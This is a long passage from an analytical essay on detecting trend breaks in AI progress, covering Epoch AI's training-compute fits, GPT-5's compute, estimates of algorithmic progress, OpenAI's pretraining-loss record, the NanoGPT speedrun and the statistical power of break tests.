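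The table shows how much each alternative changed the BIC relative to the plain exponential. A negative number favours the alternative. The percentage is the share of resampled datasets in which the alternative had the lower BIC.

| Alternative | All notable models | Top 10 by compute at release | Top 10 without AlphaGo Master and Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | +6.2 (42%) | −37.9 (100%) | −20.9 (100%) |
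| Bend and jump | +9.5 (46%) | −44.2 (100%) | −19.2 (100%) |
| Hyperbolic growth | +2.7 (24%) | +36.7 (0%) | +39.1 (0%) |

For notable models as a whole, none of the alternatives was robustly better than steady growth of 4.1× a year. According to Epoch's footnote to this result, BIC slightly favoured the plain exponential and cross-validation slightly disfavoured it, but neither preference was robust. The 90% interval for the date of a bend ran from November 2013 to October 2023, which is most of the period. Growth since February 2022 could have been anywhere from 1.5× to 11.8× a year, and Epoch said it couldn't rule out an acceleration.

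The BIC result also depends on how one counts parameters. Epoch's published scores and p-values imply that it counted the bend as three extra parameters. Counting two, a slope and a date, would cut the difference from 6.2 to 0.4, which is too small to favor either model. Counting the date alone as three, as in the modified BIC that Boldea and Hall discuss, would raise the difference to 12.

By contrast, Epoch found strong evidence that growth slowed around 2018 among frontier models, defined as those in the top ten by compute at release. Its analysis also favored a break under nearly every definition from the top 5 to the top 20. Without the two AlphaGo systems, the best description was a bend in January 2018, with a 90% interval from October 2016 to August 2019, followed by growth of 4.2× a year. Including AlphaGo or allowing a jump gives later growth rates between 3.3× and 4.8× a year.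 If the lower estimates of AlphaGo's compute are right, the two systems are not outliers, and the last column of the table is the better guide.

The 100% figures need care because Epoch resampled the real AI models, and any pattern in that data, genuine or accidental, tends to reappear in the resamples. The percentages show that the result doesn't depend on a few models, but not how often a steady trend would produce such a result by chance. Estimating that would require artificial series without a break. For Google DeepMind's top models, for example, BIC favoured a break in every resample, but the fits with a break did worse in cross-validation, so Epoch kept the plain exponential.

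Epoch suggested that developers before 2018 had been using far less compute than they could have. They could increase training compute quickly on small clusters until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, which required large dedicated clusters. Epoch wasn't confident in this explanation.

Growth in training compute for the top ten language models slowed around mid-2020 because they had caught up with the largest systems in other fields. Their compute had started far below that of those systems and grown very fast until about the time of GPT-3. After that it grew about 5× a year, much like the frontier as a whole.

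A forecaster who missed the 2018 slowdown could have overestimated the size of later training runs. In June 2020, the trend in frontier training compute since 2010 was growth of 6.9× a year. Extending that trend from GPT-3 gives a forecast of about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run by December 2023. The largest model by then, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the forecast would have been nearly six times too high. Extending the trend for all notable models, 3.2× a year, would have given a forecast nearly three times too low.

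### The record up to late 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute was growing 5× a year for language models that ranked in the top five by compute, with about 10,000-fold growth since 2020. Its newer fit to 428 notable models of all kinds since 2010 gives 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval from 4.3× to 5.2×. The largest training run in Epoch AI's table is xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The record for training compute grew 4.2× a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

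Grok 4 also exceeded a 2022 projection by Epoch AI, in which growth would gradually slow to the pace of Moore's law, most likely after 8 to 18 years. Epoch AI projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use 10^25.9 FLOP, with an upper bound of 10^26.1. Grok 4 used 10^26.7 FLOP, more than three times the upper bound.

We can infer little about 2026 from this evidence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges having limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. The companies that train the largest models have mostly stopped disclosing the information needed to estimate their compute, and a trend fitted from 2020 onwards will barely change if it has few data points from the last year. Constant 5× growth is therefore weak evidence against a recent break.

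Estimates of compute growth can depend as much on how the frontier is defined as on the data. When Epoch replaced the 0.76 cutoff with the top-ten rule in 2024, its estimate of growth since 2010 rose from 3.7× to 5.3× a year on the same database. Over five years, the higher rate yields six times as much compute.

### Why a slowdown in chips can bypass training runs

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs, and they show a recent slowdown. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but that slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

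The same slowdown is harder to see in the total stock of chips, because a sudden drop in sales growth slows the stock's growth only gradually. In January 2026, Epoch AI summarised the growth of total capacity since 2022 with a single rate of 3.3× a year. Suppose quarterly sales had long been growing 6× a year and then switched to 2.5×. The stock would grow 3.9× in the first year after the switch, 2.9× in the second and 2.6× in the third. The actual stock roughly tripled in 2025, the second year after the slowdown.

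The compute used in a training run is linked even less directly to chip sales. It depends on the number and speed of the chips, how long the run lasts and how efficiently it uses them. The number of chips depends on the developer's share of the world's supply and how much of that share goes to one run. Any of these factors can rise while chip sales slow.

Frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute has been rising, though Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about 4× a year, compared with about 3× for the world. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024,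 or about 3.3× a year.

The largest developers' compute can't outgrow the world's total indefinitely. If the top two together start with 20% of the world's compute and their share grows by a third each year, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they can't outpace the total for long. A slowdown in chip supply could therefore take years to slow the growth of training compute, though limits on training duration might slow it sooner.

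### GPT-5: break, outlier or change of definition?

Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the previous generation. Another such step would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at 5× a year gives the same figure for August 2025, when GPT-5 was released. But GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch estimates used 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it very likely fell short of the trend by a factor of roughly five or more, equivalent to about a year of growth or more.

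Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in training methods. Developers pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then improve it in post-training. For reasoning models, post-training relies heavily on reinforcement learning, or practice on tasks with feedback. Until recently, pretraining typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. From about September 2024, new techniques let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI chose to scale up post-training on a smaller model. It was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told *Transformer* that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of them.

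The shift to RL makes the training compute series harder to define. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column from training compute, which mattered little when post-training was about 1% of the total. RL compute is also harder to estimate from chip-hours. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL at only 5% to 20%. And if a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

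Adding pretraining and post-training compute together can create an apparent break. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units while post-training starts at 1 unit and grows tenfold every four months, a rate Epoch AI cites from one estimate. Over a year, the total rises from 101 to 110, then 200, then 1,100. On a log chart, the total looks flat and then rises sharply, although neither part's growth rate has changed. Epoch didn't expect post-training to keep growing that fast for much more than a year.

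Whether GPT-5 marks a break depends on which models count:

| Series | What GPT-5 does to it |
|---|---|
| Largest run to date | Nothing, since Grok 4 had set a record a month earlier |
| Top five by compute | Adds a low point, or no point at all |
| OpenAI's flagship models | Reverses the trend, in a series with only a handful of points |
| OpenAI's total research compute | Probably no reversal, since projected spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025 |

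The top-five series can hide a slowdown at a leading developer because it includes only the largest models. In Epoch's table, the fifth-largest model in August 2025 had used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 used slightly more than that, it would enter the series as a point far below the trend, but if it used slightly less, it would be left out and the trend would appear unchanged.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 fell short of 5× annual growth in training compute. They used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, whereas growth at that rate would have multiplied it by 56. Models trained with more compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly outperform them. Final training runs for the best-performing models therefore grew more slowly for a while, while the record for the largest run kept rising because other models came to set it.

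It isn't yet clear whether the slowdown among the best models lasted long enough to count as a structural break. Epoch predicted that the slowdown would end once post-training became expensive too, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Checking the prediction about GPT-6 requires a reliable compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra, but Epoch has the least data on closed models of this kind.

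## Breaks in algorithmic progress

Analysts measure algorithmic progress as the improvement left over after they account for growth in training compute. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth in output that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. This residual includes any errors in the other terms, so an error in estimating compute growth can look like a break in algorithmic progress.

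### How an error about compute becomes a break in algorithms

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, while training compute grows 5× a year. Models then improve as if compute alone were growing 6 × 5 = 30× a year, which researchers describe as 30× growth in effective compute. After two years, compute growth slows to 2.5× a year, but developers have stopped publishing their compute figures and an analyst keeps assuming 5×.

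| Yearly growth | Years 1–2 | Years 3–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual training compute | 5× | 2.5× |
| Actual algorithmic progress | 6× | 6× |
| Effective compute, inferred from capability scores | 30× | 15× |
| Algorithmic progress, if the analyst assumes 5× compute growth | 6× | 3× |

The analyst concludes that algorithmic progress halved. A break test would probably detect a break, because the bend in the capability scores is real, but the analyst is wrong about its cause.

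Even with perfect compute figures, an analyst can find a false break by misjudging how much capability rises with compute. In the formula C = k ln F + b, where C is capability and F is training compute, Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168. Suppose the true value is 0.25 and algorithmic progress is a steady 2× a year. While compute grows 5× a year, capability rises by 0.25 × (ln 2 + ln 5) = 0.576 a year. An analyst who uses 0.168 calculates 0.576 / 0.168 − ln 5 = 1.82, which means algorithmic progress of about 6.2× a year. Once compute growth slows to 2.5×, the same calculation gives 4.4×. The analyst's first estimate is about three times the true rate, and the estimate then drops when compute growth slows, even though algorithmic progress hasn't changed.

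Estimating a model's training compute from a trend can lead to large errors in measurements of algorithmic progress. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from December 2026, Anthropic used less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released that year, and far less for many of them. Epoch AI's trend of 5× annual growth in training compute, extended from GPT-4, had reached 10²⁷ FLOP by August 2025. An analyst who assumed that one of these Claude models was on the trend would overstate its compute, and understate its training efficiency, by at least a factor of ten. Some of these models are small and don't belong on a frontier trend, but analysts often have little else to go on when a model is closed.

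### Estimates of a steady yearly rate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated the eight-month halving time from more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. The tests measured how well the models predicted text in two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. The paper fitted scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size and training data, with an added term for time. Its 95% interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to algorithmic progress of 1.8× to 5.3× a year, with a central estimate of 2.8×.

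The paper uses cross-validation to choose among the many reasonable forms of such a scaling law, scoring each on data left out of the fit. This is a sensible way to avoid overfitting, but it mostly tests how well a formula fills gaps in the record. When a model from 2018 is left out, the fit still includes models from 2017 and 2019, so a formula with a constant rate can predict the missing model well and still fail on models released the year after the record ends.

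Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, so it is hard to tell from a regression which of them lowered the error. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the 2024 paper's total gain at 22,000× and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this overlap may reduce that figure by about a factor of ten. That would lower the average rate over 11 years from 2.5× to 2.0× a year.

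Later estimates use different targets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of training recipes and datasets, each representative of one year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12.0× and newer recipes improved it 3.7×, for a total of 44× if the two gains multiply.

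| Source | Period | Target | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Predicting standard texts | 2.8× (1.8× to 5.3×) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's prediction error | 2.5× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models | 1.9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to 2025 | Combined benchmark score, frontier models | 6× (1× to 50×) |

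The difference between 2.8× a year in the first row and 6× in the last does not establish that progress sped up, because the range for the later estimate contains the whole of the earlier interval. The two estimates also have different targets, since benchmark scores reflect post-training and a test of text prediction on a base model does not. Ho and colleagues describe their estimates as higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Each row is also an average over several years, which can't show whether the rate changed during that period.

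### Savings that grow with the compute budget

All these yearly rates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at any scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by taking a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, and removing its improvements one at a time. Most of them reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. The paper estimates from other research that the innovations it didn't test add less than another factor of ten. The total saving at small scale is therefore under 100×, compared with 22,000× in the historical estimate.

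Most of the gap seems to come from methods that save more compute as models get bigger. The paper compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

A new method saves a larger factor of compute at larger scales whenever error falls faster with compute under the new method than under the old. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/F^p with the old method and 1/F^q with the new one, where F is training compute and q is larger than p. If the old method uses compute F, the new one reaches the same error with less compute, by a factor proportional to F^(1 − p/q).

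The paper extrapolated its results to the training budgets of 2023 and accounted for a total gain of 3,360×. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed 352×. Another 3.7× came from "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 finding that developers should train smaller models on more data. Together, they make up 88% of the total on a log scale.

If this is right, a steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress is partly a by-product of steadily growing compute budgets. Suppose the saving from one invention grows with compute to the power 0.3. While budgets grow 4.1× a year, the rate the paper uses for notable models, the invention yields a further 4.1^0.3 = 1.5× every year without any new ideas. If budget growth slows to 2× a year, the yearly gain falls to 1.2×. A forecast that included the slower budget growth but kept algorithmic progress at 1.5× would overestimate effective compute by a factor of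 nearly two after three years. The slowdown would also produce breaks in both the compute trend and the algorithmic progress trend, so the two breaks would not be independent evidence.

The rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. A developer who trains ever larger transformers of the same design makes exponential progress relative to an LSTM, but none relative to that transformer design.

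This account is less certain because the experiments used models with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the large savings are extrapolations far beyond that size. The Chinchilla figure also assumes that developers had been following the older advice, which the paper can't confirm. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* objects that the experiments removed only six older changes, and lists many newer ones that DeepSeek and Kimi models use, such as new optimizers and more efficient forms of attention. Those models came out after 2023, so the objection does little to weaken the account of earlier progress, but it is a good reason not to apply the result to the present.

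Patel and Han's result is harder to reconcile with the paper. The paper left out gains from better data because estimates of them were too uncertain. It put those gains at no more than 3×, but Patel and Han measured 12× in small models. The figures don't conflict directly, because Patel and Han's period ends two years later and they measured benchmark scores instead of prediction error. Still, better data may explain a good part of the progress that seems to be missing at small scale.

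Cunningham and colleagues give a more general model of how algorithmic progress depends on inputs. In their simplest model, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is R^λ / Q^β, where R is research labour, Q is the efficiency already reached, and λ and β are constants. If β is positive, each advance makes the next one harder to find, and growth stays constant only as long as research keeps expanding. Their fuller model adds compute for experiments and for training. If researchers can't test ideas without chips, a shortage of chips both slows the discovery of new methods and shrinks the savings from old ones.

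### OpenAI's pretraining loss

One recent candidate for a break is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, where a token is a word or part of a word (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^−0.91, or about 40%.

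In November 2026, OpenAI published its loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. Loss was measured on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a later model. That later model was the first to produce groundbreaking results on the open mathematical problems OpenAI had been posing for more than a year.

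Two days after Raschka's post about the data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR. They fitted two line segments to the record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an unreleased internal model that also appears on OpenAI's chart.

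An acceleration is the opposite of what scaling laws predict for steady growth in compute. The usual formula is

L = E + A / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is training compute (not capability, as before). A and α are constants, and E is a floor that no model can get below, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g every year, then after t years

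L − E = (A / C₀^α) × e^(−αt ln g)

The gap between the loss (L) and the floor (E) shrinks by the same percentage each year. The loss falls at a rate of α × ln g × (L − E), where g is the yearly growth factor of compute, so it falls more slowly as the gap closes. With a floor of 0.5, an α of 0.1 and compute growth of 5× a year, a loss of 0.90 falls to 0.84 after one year, 0.79 after two and 0.75 after three. The yearly drops are 0.060, 0.051 and 0.043.

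Let g now be the annual growth factor of effective compute. For the loss to fall seven times faster, ln g would have to rise at least sevenfold. If effective compute had been growing 5× a year, it would have to grow 5⁷, or about 78,000×, a year, which is implausible. But if OpenAI's pretraining had nearly stalled and effective compute had been growing only 1.5× a year, the new rate would be 1.5⁷, or about 17×, a year. That is very fast but not absurd for a developer with two years of catching up to do.

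So the same bend could be extraordinary or fairly ordinary, depending on how compute changed before it. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without the compute data, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the residual to determine how much of the acceleration came from better methods.

The conversion is even harder because it depends on the floor, which OpenAI acknowledges it doesn't know. With an α of 0.1, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 requires 17 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 750 times as much if it is 0.6. This uncertainty can't have produced the acceleration, though, because loss falls more slowly as it approaches a floor.

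The slope ratio also depends heavily on the early part of the record, which doesn't look much like a straight line. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then hardly moved. IT之家's report gives the losses of several later models, along with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
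| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Measuring the earlier rate from GPT-4 to o3 would give a slope ratio of 25 or more, while measuring it from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would give about 9. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same base model or very similar ones, so the 13 models provide less information than 13 independent observations would.

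The table also shows how much the residual depends on the measure of output. From GPT-4o to o3, pretraining loss implies almost no progress of any kind, while AECI rose by 22 points. The gains came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. A break in loss therefore needn't coincide with a break in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's. According to IT之家, the curve also barely moves between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though AECI rose from 130 to 140.

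### Is the bend an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the held-out sample is small.

A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can distort comparisons of loss between models. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss goes up even if the model predicts the code equally well. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the switch.

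Suppose, for illustration, that o200k produces 5% fewer tokens on this code. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would then be 0.91 / 0.95 = 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-3.5's would be 1.04. The chart would be missing a drop of about 0.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Including it would raise the average fall before 2026 from 0.022 to about 0.04 a year and cut the slope ratio from 7 to about 4. The break would be much smaller, but it would still be there, because OpenAI switched tokenizers almost two years before the bend.

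Changes in training data are harder to rule out. Patel and Han chose not to compare their models by loss on a fixed dataset because the models had learned from different data. OpenAI's test is entirely code, so adding code to the training mix could lower the loss faster than it improves the model in general. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its oldest models, whose training data makes their ability to predict code a poor guide to their other abilities. If the mix shifted towards code around the start of 2026, some of the acceleration would come from a change in what the test measures.

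With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model and well below GPT-4.5's. Because another developer reached a similar loss, the fall is less likely to come from a quirk of OpenAI's training. However, a single model can't help date the bend.

To compare developers that use different tokenizers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. Recalculating OpenAI's record in bits per byte would also settle the tokenizer question.

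### Catching up or speeding up

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and partly to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for the ordinary explanation and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, came a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining, OpenAI could also use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for another large training run, which outsiders usually expect to take three or four months. gw doesn't claim that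 this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

Catch-up is a good default explanation. It fits the long flat stretch in the loss record and Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, in which OpenAI put its effort into post-training on a smaller model. A developer that catches up gets a large one-off improvement, spread over a few models, and then returns to roughly its old rate. This is a level shift, but two line segments fitted to its first few months will show a slope change. If AI is speeding up the research itself, by contrast, the steeper slope should last.

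The two explanations imply different results for the next models. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the rate since February 2026, but in around three years at the earlier rate. A model that reached 0.70 in five or six months would not prove automation, because the catching up might still be under way. If loss stayed above 0.70 for a long time, that would be strong evidence against a lasting change.

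Independent evidence also suggests that automation has played a small role, at least until recently. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips, if each extra ECI point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reported speedups of AI engineers that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They call the calculation rough and think the figure has been rising.

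### Records in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the need to estimate compute. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips, and the record history is public. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes after 82 improvements, a 33-fold speedup. The average improvement was 4.4%.

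That is roughly five- or sixfold a year, which seems hard to reconcile with slow algorithmic progress at small scale. But contestants tune everything for one target on one type of machine, and code can also cut the time by making better use of the chips without reducing the number of operations. Some of the ideas do transfer to large models. METR (2026) notes that the Muon optimizer, a contribution to the speedrun, has since been used in models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

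A forum commenter ran a sup-F test on the sequence of records and found the most significant break at record 12. AI agents can't have caused it, because METR credits them with only four records, all recent as of April 2026. The result is also weak evidence of a break. Each contestant starts from the previous record's code, so one unusually good idea lowers every later time, which makes a sup-F test find breaks too easily. Testing the size of each improvement instead of the record times would avoid this.

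The result can also depend on whether progress is plotted against record number or date, because the records came at very uneven intervals. If contestants switched from submitting one 10% improvement a month to five 2% improvements a month, progress per record would fall by four-fifths while progress per month stayed the same. Forecasters should normally test for breaks in progress over calendar time.

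METR has also used the speedrun to measure what AI agents can contribute. It started six models from record 78, set in March 2026, and let each spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 improved the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that each 1% improvement by people costs $2,500. At that rate, the same budget would have produced an improvement of about 4%. The tested models are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and the result is weak evidence of what OpenAI's newest systems can do for its pretraining.

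Analysts can also look for acceleration in research output. METR's *Notes* describes an August 2026 study in which Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models had raised the rate. Counts of discoveries don't depend on a model of compute, but they also rise when more people are searching.

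## Why a few data points are rarely enough

TasteVal's trend is based on 17 models and OpenAI's loss record on 13. A test's power is the probability that it detects a break of a given size when there is one. If a test has low power on series this short, its failure to find a break is weak evidence that the trend has held.

### The shortest possible delay

The best case gives a lower limit on how long it takes to detect a break. Suppose an analyst knows the old trend line exactly and the date on which its slope may have changed. Developers release N frontier models a year. Each model deviates from the trend by a random error with standard deviation σ, and after the break the slope differs from the old one by δ per year.

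A model released t years after the break will on average lie δt away from the old line. To estimate δ, the analyst fits a line to these gaps that starts from zero at the break. The standard error of the estimate is σ divided by the square root of the sum of t² over the new models. With N models a year for T years, that sum is about NT³/3. The test statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and its average value is

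z = δ √(NT³/3) / σ

At the 5% level, the break is significant if the statistic is more than 1.96 away from zero. The statistic varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 short. For 80% power, the average therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8. Solving for T gives the detection delay:

T = (3z²σ² / (Nδ²))^(1/3)

For example, if a capability index speeds up from 8 to 15.5 points a year, the slope ratio is 1.9, about what Ho and colleagues found for 2024. With six frontier models a year and a σ of 2 points, the delay is (3 × 2.8² × 2² / (6 × 7.5²))^(1/3) = 0.65 years, or about eight months, so four models are enough to detect the change.

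If growth in training compute falls from 5× to 3× a year, δ is log₁₀ 5 − log₁₀ 3 = 0.22 powers of ten. With five models a year and a σ of 0.4 powers of ten, the delay is about 2.5 years. By then the old trend overestimates compute by a factor of about 3.5. If errors are normally distributed, a σ of 0.4 falls between the 0.29 implied by Epoch AI's "confident" band and the 0.61 implied by its "likely" band. A σ of 0.61 would lengthen the delay to 3.3 years.

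The delay is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of models a year, so halving the delay takes eight times as many models. Halving the noise shortens the delay by 37%, as much as quadrupling the number of models would.

Low power also makes the breaks that a test detects look larger than they are. Five months after the break in the index, power is only 30%, and the result is significant only when noise pushes the estimate up. The significant estimates of δ therefore average about 13.5 points a year, although the true value is 7.5. An analyst who reported a break at that stage would typically put the slope ratio at 2.7 instead of 1.9.

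### Why real delays are longer

In practice, the analyst also has to estimate the old line. Suppose there are P years of earlier models, as frequent and as noisy as the later ones, and the two lines have to meet at the break. The delay becomes TP / (P − T), where T is the best-case delay. If P is at most T, the test never reaches 80% power, however long the analyst waits, because the old slope remains too uncertain.

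The analyst also rarely knows the break date, and having to search over possible dates raises the threshold for statistical significance. The table uses a threshold of 3 for illustration.

| What the analyst knows | Capability index | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old line and break date | 8 months | 2.5 years |
| Break date, plus 2 years of earlier data for the index and 6 for compute | 12 months | 4.2 years |
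| The same earlier data, but no break date | 16 months | 6.3 years |

The delays also grow if the level may have jumped when the slope changed, because the gap from the old line is then weak evidence about the slope. Even when the old line and the date of the change are known, the delays grow by 59%, to about 12 months and 3.9 years.

A gradual change is also harder to detect. Epoch AI points out that real accelerations may be more continuous than the single break its method looks for. If the index's growth rate took a year to rise from 8 to 15.5 points per year, the best-case detection delay would be about 14 months instead of eight.

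### Epoch's simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues tested detection on artificial data. In a typical setup, 600 models came out at random dates between 2020 and 2030, an average of 60 a year. Their true capability rose at a constant rate until the start of 2027 and faster afterwards, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks of steadily rising difficulty and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100%.

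They then estimated capabilities from the scores and fitted a trend with one bend, mainly to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a threshold.

At moderate noise, they detected a doubling within two to three months when all models sped up. With 60 models a year and a σ of 0.05, the formula gives similar times of 2.4 months if capability had been growing by 0.35 units a year, the rate in their example, and 1.8 months at 0.55 units, the rate they measured for real frontier models. The match is partly luck. Fewer than 60 models a year set records, which should have slowed detection, but the slope-ratio rule was much more lenient than a test at the 5% level, which should have sped it up.

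The formula predicts the effect of noise accurately. An eightfold increase in noise should make the detection delay 8^(2/3), or 4.0, times as long, and in the simulations it became 4.1 times as long. But the formula overestimates how much a larger acceleration speeds up detection. A fourfold acceleration changes the slope three times as much as a doubling, so detection should take about half as long. In the simulations it was only slightly faster, which surprised the researchers. This may be because the slope after a fitted bend takes a few models to settle, whatever the size of the change.

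These delays would be longer in a typical frontier series. With six models a year instead of 60, the formula gives a delay of four to five months. The simulated noise was also low, equal to one or two months of progress, compared with three in the index example.

False alarms are the larger problem. Their rate averaged 38% but ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose one record in ten contains a real doubling and the method catches 80% of them. At the average false-alarm rate, only 19% of its alarms would be real, compared with 64% if the rate were 5%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

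On the real data, the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. This was below the method's threshold of 2, so it did not detect the 2024 acceleration.

### Breaks at the end of the record

A break among the newest models leaves few observations after it. Unusual errors tend to average out over many observations, but not over two or three. The Chow test is therefore unreliable in this situation unless the errors are independent and normally distributed, however long the earlier record is. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, developed a test that works even if only one observation follows the break.

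A normal distribution is a doubtful assumption for AI capabilities. When Ho and colleagues tested the scatter of real models around their trend, three of four tests found a departure from normality.

Andrews's approach avoids the assumption by comparing how badly the last few observations fit the old trend with how badly each earlier run of the same length fits it. *End-of-Sample Cointegration Breakdown Tests* (Andrews and Kim, 2003) extended the idea to series with trends and to series in which shocks never fade.

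Both tests allow a short period after the break but need a long one before it. Suppose an analyst suspects that a break came just before the last three models in a series of 17. The 14 earlier models contain 12 overlapping runs of three. Even if the last three fit worse than every earlier run, the smallest probability the comparison can give is about one in 12, or 8%. Reaching the 5% level would take at least 22 earlier models, all following a single stable trend.

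### Errors that carry over

The formula also assumes that one model's error says nothing about the next one's, which is doubtful because developers build on earlier models.

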